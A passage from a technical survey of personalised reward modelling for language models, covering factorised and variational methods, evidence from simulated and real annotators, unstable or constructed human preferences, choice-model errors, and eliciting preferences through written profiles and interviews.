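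PReF and LoRe give each new person a single set of weights, with no indication of how reliable it is, whether the person has answered three questions or thirty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each person by a normal distribution. Its method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), uses a network to convert each comparison into an estimate and a variance, then averages the estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. If one comparison gives 1.0 with a variance of 1, and another gives 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 and its variance is 0.8.

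VRF represents every base reward by a normal distribution in the same space, and a person's weight on a base reward is larger the closer the two distributions lie. To predict a choice, it calculates the average reward difference μ across the base rewards and their variance σ² around that average, both weighted by the person's weights. It then replaces the usual reward difference with

μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)

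If μ is 2 and all the base rewards agree, the predicted chance is 88%. If they disagree and σ² is 4, it falls to 78%. Lowering the prediction when the base rewards disagree makes the model less overconfident. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 68% smaller than for a pooled model.

For a given set of weights, dividing by a positive number doesn't change which answer the model favours, so any gain in held-out accuracy must come from training. The variance also mixes uncertainty about a person's taste with disagreement between the styles they like. If hundreds of comparisons show that someone likes several styles equally, σ² will still be large whenever those styles disagree, even though the developer knows their taste well.

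### Borrowing from similar people

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) connects people and answers in a graph, with separate kinds of link for answers a person preferred and answers they rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each person's profile using the answers linked to them, and each answer's profile using the people linked to it. Two people who have never judged the same answer can end up with similar profiles because both resemble a third person.

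The method gives a new person a profile without any fitting. It averages the profiles of their neighbours, who are existing people that preferred at least one of the same answers. A neighbour's weight depends on how probable their profile makes the new person's choices. Suppose one neighbour's profile gives each of eight choices a 90% chance, and another's gives each a 50% chance. The eight choices together are about 110 times as probable under the first profile, so with the method's temperature set to 1, the first neighbour gets about 110 times the weight. At that setting, the weighting is the same calculation as Bayes' rule with each neighbour's profile as a candidate.

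In a test with four simulated types, this weighted average was 61.6% accurate, compared with 59.9% for a plain average and 59.2% for fitting the newcomer's profile from scratch. But borrowing requires the newcomer to judge answers that other people have already judged, so the developer needs a standard set of questions.

### Networks that take the examples as input

A developer can also train a network to convert a person's comparisons directly into a profile, or to take them as input alongside a new answer and output its score. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces a profile. It is fast because the network does all its learning beforehand, but it may make poor use of additional comparisons. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people, VPL scored 78% with 5 comparisons and 80% with both 10 and 20, while PReF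 rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. The paper describes these figures in the text as a measure of how well the reward model separates preferred from rejected answers and in the caption as win rates, neither of which is held-out accuracy.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, argue that a fixed network gives only a coarse approximation when its input is sparse, while fitting weights from scratch overfits. Their method, meta reward modelling, keeps the factorised formula and learns a good starting point for the weights. In training, it takes a few fitting steps on part of one person's comparisons and tests the resulting weights on the rest. It then adjusts the starting point and the base rewards so that the same few steps would have predicted the held-out comparisons better. After this is repeated across many people, a newcomer's weights need only a short adjustment from the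 starting point. Training gives more weight to people whose held-out choices it predicts badly, but a high error may mean either that a person has unusual tastes or that they answer erratically.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two ways of fitting a reward model to a new person. The first gives the model past comparisons or a written summary as input. The second, test-time training, adjusts the model itself to one person's examples before scoring. All three of the paper's benchmarks use simulated people.

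### Accuracy on simulated people

The table shows held-out accuracy for newcomers, people who supplied no training data for the base rewards. The PersonalLLM results are from the setting with the most varied tastes.

| Method and source | Benchmark | Answers per newcomer | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM | 9 | 90.5% | 88.6% |
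| PReF, Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM | 9 | 90.5% | 81.1% |
| VRF, Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| CoPL, Choi and colleagues | Two types | 8 | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| CoPL, Choi and colleagues | Four types | 16 | 55.7% | 61.6% |

LoRe beats the pooled model in tests by its developers, Bose and colleagues, but loses to it in tests by Lee and colleagues. Bose and colleagues used the frozen features of an existing reward model, whereas Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an entire 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Even with that difference, the reversal shows that LoRe's formula alone does not guarantee an improvement. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by people in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new people, so much of what it learned did not carry over.

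Personalisation helps mainly on pairs that people disagree about, so its benefit can be hard to see in accuracy averaged over all pairs. Choi and colleagues divided the test pairs for two types into those on which the types agree and those on which they disagree. For people in the training data, the pooled model was right on 74.5% of the pairs where the types agree and 49.9% of the pairs where they disagree, which is no better than chance. If 20% of pairs divide people and a perfect personal model is right on 75% of those instead of 50%, overall accuracy rises by just 5 points.

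These benchmarks also favour factorisation by design. PersonalLLM creates each person's taste as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, so factorisation's central assumption is true. In Choi and colleagues' tests, each type of person prioritises one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and thousands of existing people share each newcomer's type.

### Accuracy on real people

For real people, the researchers used PRISM and a set of paid annotators' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

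| Method and source | Data | Answers per newcomer | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe, Lee and colleagues | PRISM | about 10 | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| VRF, Lee and colleagues | PRISM | about 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.4% | 61.0% |
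| VRF, Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |

The ten-point gain from about four answers is probably an error. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's public code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the network with brackets and quotation marks around them, and a model could pick the winner by the punctuation. Held-out accuracy did not expose the mistake because the test pairs had the same formatting. Accuracy was about 98% with this code and about 59% after the correction, no better than the existing reward model that LoRe starts from. Eldagla and colleagues write that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed their higher published figures to the bug.

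Without that result, the gains on real people range from −0.5 to 2.4 points. VRF's gains are the most consistent, at 1.4 and 2.0 points, but personalization may not account for all of them. When Lee and colleagues removed the variance adjustment from training and kept the personal weights, accuracy on PRISM newcomers fell to 58.1%, below the pooled model's. The adjustment makes training less sensitive to ambiguous comparisons, and a similar one might improve a pooled model too.

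Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, each of whom made 30 comparisons. The first 15 determined the person's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it rewritten to suit those weights. The volunteers preferred the rewritten answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This figure is not in the table because it is a win rate, which measures how much people liked the answers.

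People noticed a difference after 15 answers, which is encouraging, but the rewritten answers might have won because they had qualities that most people like, such as a clearer layout. A stronger test would also show each volunteer an answer rewritten to suit another volunteer's weights. If people liked those just as much, the improvement would have little to do with their own tastes.

### How much of the gain is personal

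Eldagla and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reward models. Their method, reward basis decomposition, divides each person's weights into two parts:

person's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting every deviation to zero leaves only the shared weights, which give one reward model for the whole population. The difference in accuracy between the models with and without deviations shows what the personal part contributes. A further control was to score each person's held-out pairs with the reward fitted to another person chosen at random.

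They first tried this on 60 simulated people with known, often opposing tastes. A person's own reward predicted their choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than another person's did. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, a larger collection of comparisons from five countries, this advantage was about zero.

This zero could be misleading because the fitting procedure penalises large deviations. If the penalty shrinks them all to almost nothing, everyone's reward will be nearly the same, and swapping rewards between people will make no difference. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the Community Alignment fit with penalties of different strengths and with none. Even without a penalty, adding the deviations changed accuracy by −0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons did not produce a gain either.

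They also fitted 60 newcomers from Community Alignment, with the base rewards and shared weights frozen.

| Answers from each newcomer | Shared weights only | With personal deviation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The existing reward model that supplied the features scored 63.8% on these newcomers. The personalised model at 50 answers scored 2.3 points higher, but the shared weights account for all of that gain, and the personal part slightly reduces it. A developer who compared only these two models might wrongly credit the gain to personalisation.

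People may have personal tastes that the method failed to find. To check that 15 comparisons per person could be enough, Eldagla and colleagues split people from PRISM into two groups and altered the features of their comparisons to give the groups opposite tastes. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong difference with this amount of data. But the artificial preference was half as large as the typical difference between two answers' features, and real differences in taste may be much weaker. All the features also came from a single frozen reward model trained to capture what people generally prefer, so they may have lost distinctions that matter to only some people. VRF adjusts its features during training, which might explain its small gains, but Lee and colleagues did not run the test with another person's weights.

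### Why a fit can fail

Asking a person more questions cannot reveal a preference that the base rewards leave out. Suppose the base rewards are detail and warmth, and a new person cares only about accuracy. If the accurate answers in their comparisons also tend to be the detailed ones, the fitted model will put a large weight on detail. It will later recommend a detailed but wrong answer over a short, correct one. Each additional comparison reduces the calculated uncertainty, even though the weights remain wrong.

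PReF's volunteers faced this risk. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the base rewards from simulated people, each of whom had two traits from a list of fourteen, such as preferring concise answers. The weights could not capture a volunteer's taste for anything unrelated to that list. Real data would cover more, but few datasets have many people judging the same pairs. PRISM lacks this overlap, so the team filled the gaps with judgements from language models simulating users.

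LoRe has a narrower version of the problem, because its weights cannot be negative. If its only base reward is for detail, it cannot represent someone who dislikes detail. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation, LoRe with one base reward was right 51% of the time, while their method, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time. LoRe matched this once it had a second base reward, which could be the opposite of the first.

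Adding base rewards lets the model represent more tastes, but it also means estimating more weights for each new person. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave PReF 40 answers per person on their expanded version of PRISM, accuracy improved little beyond 6 base rewards. VRF did best with 8 or 12, depending on the dataset.

With only a few answers, the safest profile is close to the average one. A developer can keep a newcomer's profile close to the average by penalising its distance from the shared weights instead of from zero. Eldagla and colleagues used this penalty and still lost about a point with five answers, which suggests the penalty was too weak for so little data. A stronger penalty would remove the loss but would also give newcomers almost the same reward as everyone else.

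A developer also has almost no way to tell whether personalisation has helped one person. If someone answers 20 additional test questions and the model is right about 65% of the time, the margin of error is about 21 points, roughly ten times the gains that VRF achieved on real people. The developer therefore has to test across many newcomers, and compare each person's own weights with both the shared weights and somebody else's.

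## Whether a judgement reflects a stable preference

Every method so far assumes that people have a preference before they see the question, and that their answers reflect it with some error. If some answers don't reflect an existing preference, personal weights fitted to them will predict little. This is one possible reason why Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights on real data.

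People sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months later, and he concluded that many had no stable attitude to measure.

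Some people form an opinion on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. In a preference reversal, for example, someone picks A over B in a direct choice but gives B the higher score on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. A constructed preference still shows what the person weighed on that occasion, but another wording might have led them to weigh something else.

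People can also hold a firm preference but read the question differently from its author, like the annotators in the earlier example who disagreed about what "better" meant. Each may give the same answer every time, so repeating the question cannot reveal the misunderstanding. Developers can find it by asking annotators how they understood the instructions.

### Repeated scores for similar items

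Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two datasets in which the same person scored similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

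| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Both shares probably overstate how unstable people are. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a person may reasonably score two different answers differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. By the classification in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 cases (over 40%) a person scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

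The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored exactly the same prompt and answer from the same system at least twice. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a middling score for an answer that only repeated the question, and one to a real but unsettled view. They had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among answers in general. The classification also depended heavily on content. All 18 cases involving greetings,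 thanks and similar pleasantries counted as non-attitudes, largely because the researchers could not think of a preference anyone might hold about them.

A person's scores can also drift while their comparisons stay the same. Someone who gives a polite greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude one every time. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so these results apply to them only indirectly.

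### Effects of wording

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
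| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people's scores for the app changed a lot, but in both directions, and the average barely moved. Averaging over enough people removes this instability. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and a larger sample would only measure the fall more precisely. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to treat one wording as more dangerous.

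Three pairs are too few to show how common such shifts are. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and an annotator might disagree. One reactor prompt is about ignoring alarms and the other is about suppressing automatic shutdown, and some people may consider these different acts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% fits the sum of those counts if there were about 150 prompts, in which case filtering out the less consistent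 half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, so the effect of filtering by consistency is only the number of flips beyond that.

The measure of consistency is questionable too. It is the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected in random sets of that person's scores. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 therefore looks inconsistent, although they may be distinguishing well between mild and serious cases. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret to mean that unstable judgements are more permissive. Another explanation is that people who consider almost everything in a theme harmful have less varied scores. Nobody has shown that filtering people by consistency improves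 a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call that an open question.

### Moral choices over two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about comparisons. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who passed all attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions, over up to two weeks.

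On average, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would do so about 34% of the time, rather than 50%, because the usual choice is whichever one the person made more often. An average of 20% is therefore closer to random than it sounds.

Much of this instability is compatible with a fixed preference. Judgements were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly split. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern even for someone whose weights never change, because choices between options with similar rewards are nearly random.

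Some people's weights did seem to change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. A model fitted to 60 choices has a sizeable error, but there is no reason for that error to grow with the time between sessions. The correlation was small (−0.12), though the study covered only days and preferences may change more over months or years.

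The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures of stability. The 147 people who were stable on both relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave to each. Reward models fitted to each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. Predictions for the unstable group also got significantly worse with time since training in three of four tests.

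A person who considers fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired. The developer should update the preference profile if the person has worked out what matters, but keep the earlier one if they are tired. Some methods give more weight to recent choices, which would be a mistake if the person was tired. The choices can look identical in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons.

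### Unstable answers and the gap between saying and choosing

Unstable answers complicate any comparison between what people say and what they do. Suppose someone picks A with probability p whenever they face a particular question, and each answer is independent of the others. Two of their answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 80% when p is about 0.89. Now suppose a researcher asks the person for a hypothetical choice and later observes a real one. If both depend on exactly the same preference, and therefore the same p, they will also agree only 80% of the time. The 20% disagreement does not show a gap between saying and choosing, because the person disagrees with themselves just as often. This also holds when p varies between people and questions, as long as it is the same for the hypothetical and the real choice.

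The direction of the disagreements is more informative. Suppose 100 people say whether they would buy something and later decide whether to buy it.

| Case | Said yes, did not buy | Said no, bought | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable answers | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Gap between saying and choosing | 18 | 2 | 20% |

In the top row, the changes cancel out, so the number of buyers matches the number who said yes. In the bottom row, 16 fewer people buy than said they would, a difference that random changes would very rarely produce. Economists call this kind of difference hypothetical bias.

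A researcher needs to know how often people repeat their answers before interpreting any disagreement. That rate can be misleadingly high if people remember their first answer or always press the left button. Waiting between questions and shuffling the positions of the options, as Keswani and colleagues did, reduces both problems.

The repeat rate also limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the same repeat rate can correspond to different limits. If everyone gives their usual answer 89% of the time, the repeat rate is about 80%, and a perfect model that always predicts the usual answer is right 89% of the time. The repeat rate is also 80% if people always give the same answer to 60% of questions and choose between two answers at random on the other 40%, but a perfect model is then right only 80% of the time. Telling these cases apart takes more than two answers to each question. The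 difference matters because people in the first case have a weak preference about everything, while those in the second have firm preferences about most questions and none about the rest.

### Choosing by a different rule

Collecting more answers reduces the error from random instability, but it does not correct a wrong choice model, the assumption about how people turn rewards into choices. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong even when people's answers are perfectly stable.

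When people compare two clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, most methods assume that they judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. They may instead judge by regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. For example, winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but judged by regret, buying the ticket was a mistake either way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies both rules in a game where the reward is −1 for each move, 1 for a coin, and 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game.

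Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 44. In clip A it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best reward still available afterwards | 41 | 47 |
| Regret: 44 minus both rows above | 5 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who judges by partial return picks A 73% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks B 99% of the time. If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the developer will take the near-unanimous choice of B as evidence that the squares on B's route are rewarding in themselves. A vehicle trained on that reward might get more of it by circling those squares than by reaching the goal. More comparisons would make the reward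 estimate more precise without correcting this error.

This matters less for a single chatbot answer, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat as a one-step decision where the rules largely coincide. It should matter more when people judge long conversations or multi-step tasks.

They tried to get people to judge the way the developer assumes they do. In each experiment, they taught participants the game's true rewards, then measured how well each rule predicted the participants' comparisons.

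| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use one rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave the same training, then tested people on a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true rewards, so it works only as a demonstration. Training people and rewording the question are practical. The researchers replaced the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

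Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider both the rewards in the clip and where the vehicle ended up, including any luck with the tunnels. The only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

The learned reward did not always improve when people followed the intended rule more closely. The reward learned from people trained in partial return led to good behaviour less often than the reward learned from untrained people. Both reworded questions improved the learned reward in the game without tunnels. Each person supplied about 50 judgements, and the significance tests compare individual judgements, so they provide little evidence about whether the effects would hold for people other than the nine or ten in each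 group.

People without special training already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return in the new game. A developer might therefore do better to assume from the start that people follow regret, although fitting a reward is then harder because it requires estimating the best reward available from every position. Rewording the question is also risky when nobody knows the true reward. If asked about good decision-making, people may judge competence when the developer wanted to know which outcome they would like.

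### Mistaken beliefs about the world

People's choices also depend on what they think will happen. Suppose a shortcut passes a cliff edge and takes 5 steps, while a detour takes 11. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, arriving adds 10, and a fall subtracts 100. If the ground is firm, the shortcut is worth 5 and the detour −1. Someone who wrongly believes that the shortcut carries a one-in-three chance of falling values it at roughly −30 and chooses the detour. A reward model fitted on the assumption that this person knows the ground is firm will misrepresent the choice as a preference for longer walks.

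Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help plan a character's route past holes in the ground to a cookie. They told a randomly chosen half that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery, but gave both groups the same goal. The participants never saw the character move, so they could not find out whether they were right.

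The instructions changed people's beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs affected their feedback, whether they compared two routes, corrected a route by dragging it, or interrupted a route with obstacles. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, since the instructions stated outright whether the edges were dangerous. To reduce that risk, the researchers described the ground without telling people which route to choose.

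Beliefs about the system can have a similar effect. According to Shaheen and colleagues, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's preferences between behaviours depend on what they believe the agent can do.

The same problem arises with chatbots. In the PRISM example about South Africa, an annotator who wrongly believed that Jacob Zuma was still president would have preferred the wrong answer, even if they cared only about accuracy. Hiring more annotators with the same belief would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer, but giving them a search engine could correct the belief.

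A developer who cannot correct people's beliefs may be able to model those beliefs instead. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) simulated users who misunderstood what their controls did. Standard methods could not recover the users' rewards from their actions, but a choice model that included an estimate of the users' beliefs recovered the rewards accurately. Feedback alone often cannot show whether someone avoids a path because they dislike it or because they think it is dangerous, so the developer usually needs other evidence. One way to get it is to ask people how likely they think a fall is, as Shaheen and colleagues did.

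### Whether richer noise models are enough

One response to all these problems is to keep the standard approach and model errors in more detail. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argued that models of human feedback should be personal, depend on context and change over time. A simple step in this direction is to multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number *a* that represents each annotator's consistency. For someone who answers at random, *a* is zero and the model ignores their answers. For comparisons near an even split, an annotator whose *a* is 0.5 provides a quarter as much information about the reward difference as one whose *a* is 1.

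Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that the models don't separate answers with no opinion behind them, which should be discarded, from constructed preferences, which may be informative as long as the wording stays the same. They also point to a link between inconsistency and permissive harm scores that a model of random errors would miss, though that evidence depends on their questionable measure of consistency.

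Their argument is weakest for non-attitudes, because giving random answers no weight has the same effect as discarding them. It is stronger for wording effects and mistaken beliefs that many people share. A model can include a term for the effect of wording, but if everyone sees the same wording, the developer cannot separate that effect from the reward. A richer model is useful only after the developer has varied the wording, repeated some questions or asked people what they believe.

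Repeating questions is cheap in a large project. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds 500 judgements and $250. If people give the same answer 80% of the time, 500 repeats measure that rate to within 3.5 percentage points. For one annotator with 20 repeats, the margin is about 18 points, which is narrow enough to identify someone who answers at random but too wide to rank the rest.

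The check is much less practical for a new user who will answer only 15 questions. Five repeats would take up a third of the questions and still leave a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. The developer would have to estimate the user's consistency mainly from other people who answered the same questions twice.

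## Learning preferences from written statements

A person can convey much more in a sentence than in a comparison. Someone who asks for "short, formal and blunt" answers states three either-or preferences in one request. Learning three such preferences took at least 16 comparisons in the earlier example, where the person's judgements were 75% reliable. The request can replace those comparisons only if it describes what the person will actually prefer and the developer can turn it into a reward.

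### From text to a reward

The usual method is to give a language model the person's text and two answers, and ask for the probability that this person would prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry formula, used in reverse, turns this probability into a difference in reward. For example, a probability of 80% gives a difference of about 1.4. The developer can also ask the model to score each answer separately, which avoids circular predictions that put A above B, B above C and C above A. Or the developer can skip the scores and add the text to an assistant's instructions.

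These methods work without fitting weights to the person because the language model has already learned what formal writing looks like and which tastes tend to go together. This knowledge acts as a prior, so it can mislead. For example, a model might wrongly predict that someone who asks for blunt answers also dislikes long ones.

The written statements may be instructions, questionnaire results, or an interview transcript. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes its profiles from a questionnaire in which 959 Americans rated, from 1 to 6, how similar they were to the people in 57 descriptions. Each description belongs to one of 19 values, and a person's score for a value is their average rating on its descriptions, relative to their average across all the values. Someone who rates every description 5 therefore gets the same flat profile as someone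 who rates every description 3.

A language model can also write the text from a person's earlier judgements. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other people's data, then predicted the person's remaining ratings from the description. On four large datasets, the descriptions gave over 70% of the reduction in prediction error that the raw ratings gave, compared with a model that knew nothing about the person. The raw ratings still predicted best, but a person can read a description and correct it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) similarly aims to express what a preference model has inferred as short written preferences that people can edit.

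Sorensen and colleagues also tried sharing a few descriptions among everyone. On two of the four datasets, one on judging toxicity and one on answering opinion polls, eight shared descriptions predicted about as well as a separate one for each person. For those tasks, the descriptions may have captured little more than a person's preference type.

### An interview, step by step

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced a way for a language model to collect the text by interviewing the person. To learn which articles someone wants to read, the procedure is:

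1. The developer gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and asks it for an informative question that is easy to answer.
2. The person answers in their own words, at any length.
3. The developer adds the question and answer to the transcript, then repeats steps 1 and 2 until five minutes have passed.
4. GPT-4 receives the transcript and a new article, and outputs the probability that the person would want to read it.

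In one version, GPT-4 asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. In another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it invented articles for the person to accept or reject. The third version resembles active query selection, but without a fixed pool of options. None of the versions calculates expected information gain, so the quality of the questions depends on how well GPT-4 judges what would be informative.

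Li and colleagues tested the interviews on 388 people and three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. In 6 of 10 settings, five minutes of interviewing raised the predicted probability of a person's actual answers more than a paragraph written by that person did. Interviews with yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every task, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to confirm this for the moral task. For articles, interviews also did better than having people label real examples. People found interviews no more demanding than writing, and their later answers showed no sign that the interview had changed what they wanted.

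For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The written rule was probably just incomplete, and an interviewer could have exposed the gap by asking about a ".edu" address.

Later systems change how the interview proceeds and what it produces. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask broad questions for about five turns, then specific ones. *VISTA* (2026) picks survey questions by how much information the answer is expected to give about the responses the developer wants to predict. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the best opening question, so some people answer fewer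 questions than others. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the language model signals when it has enough information and then writes general rules. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) produces a written profile for a second model, which is told to use only the preferences the person stated and neutral defaults for everything else. This prevents the second model from inventing preferences, but it also rules out correct guesses.

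Interviewing is now cheap enough for very large studies. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a language model interviewed 80,508 people in 70 languages, asking a fixed list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to each answer. It is less certain how good language models' questions are. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested seven recent models on interviewing simulated clients about the software they wanted, and found that the models had limited competence. Having the models reason before each question shortened the interviews but did not reliably uncover more of what the clients needed.

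Longer interviews help with some predictions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the participants' answers to 150 questions from a national social survey. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

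| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The short paragraph added almost nothing, while the interview added about ten points. But the gain did not extend to economic games played for real money, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.21 for people's own choices two weeks later.

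*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports a similar result for 46 people and 25 dilemmas. A model predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly with the full interview transcript and 39.2% with no information, while guessing the majority's answer was right 40.7% of the time. The study is small, but its confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three points. Interviews about someone's life and opinions seem to reveal more about their other opinions than about how they make trade-offs. Li and colleagues asked about the task itself and got useful answers in five minutes, so a developer should probably ask about the decisions the system will make.

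### Conditions and reasons

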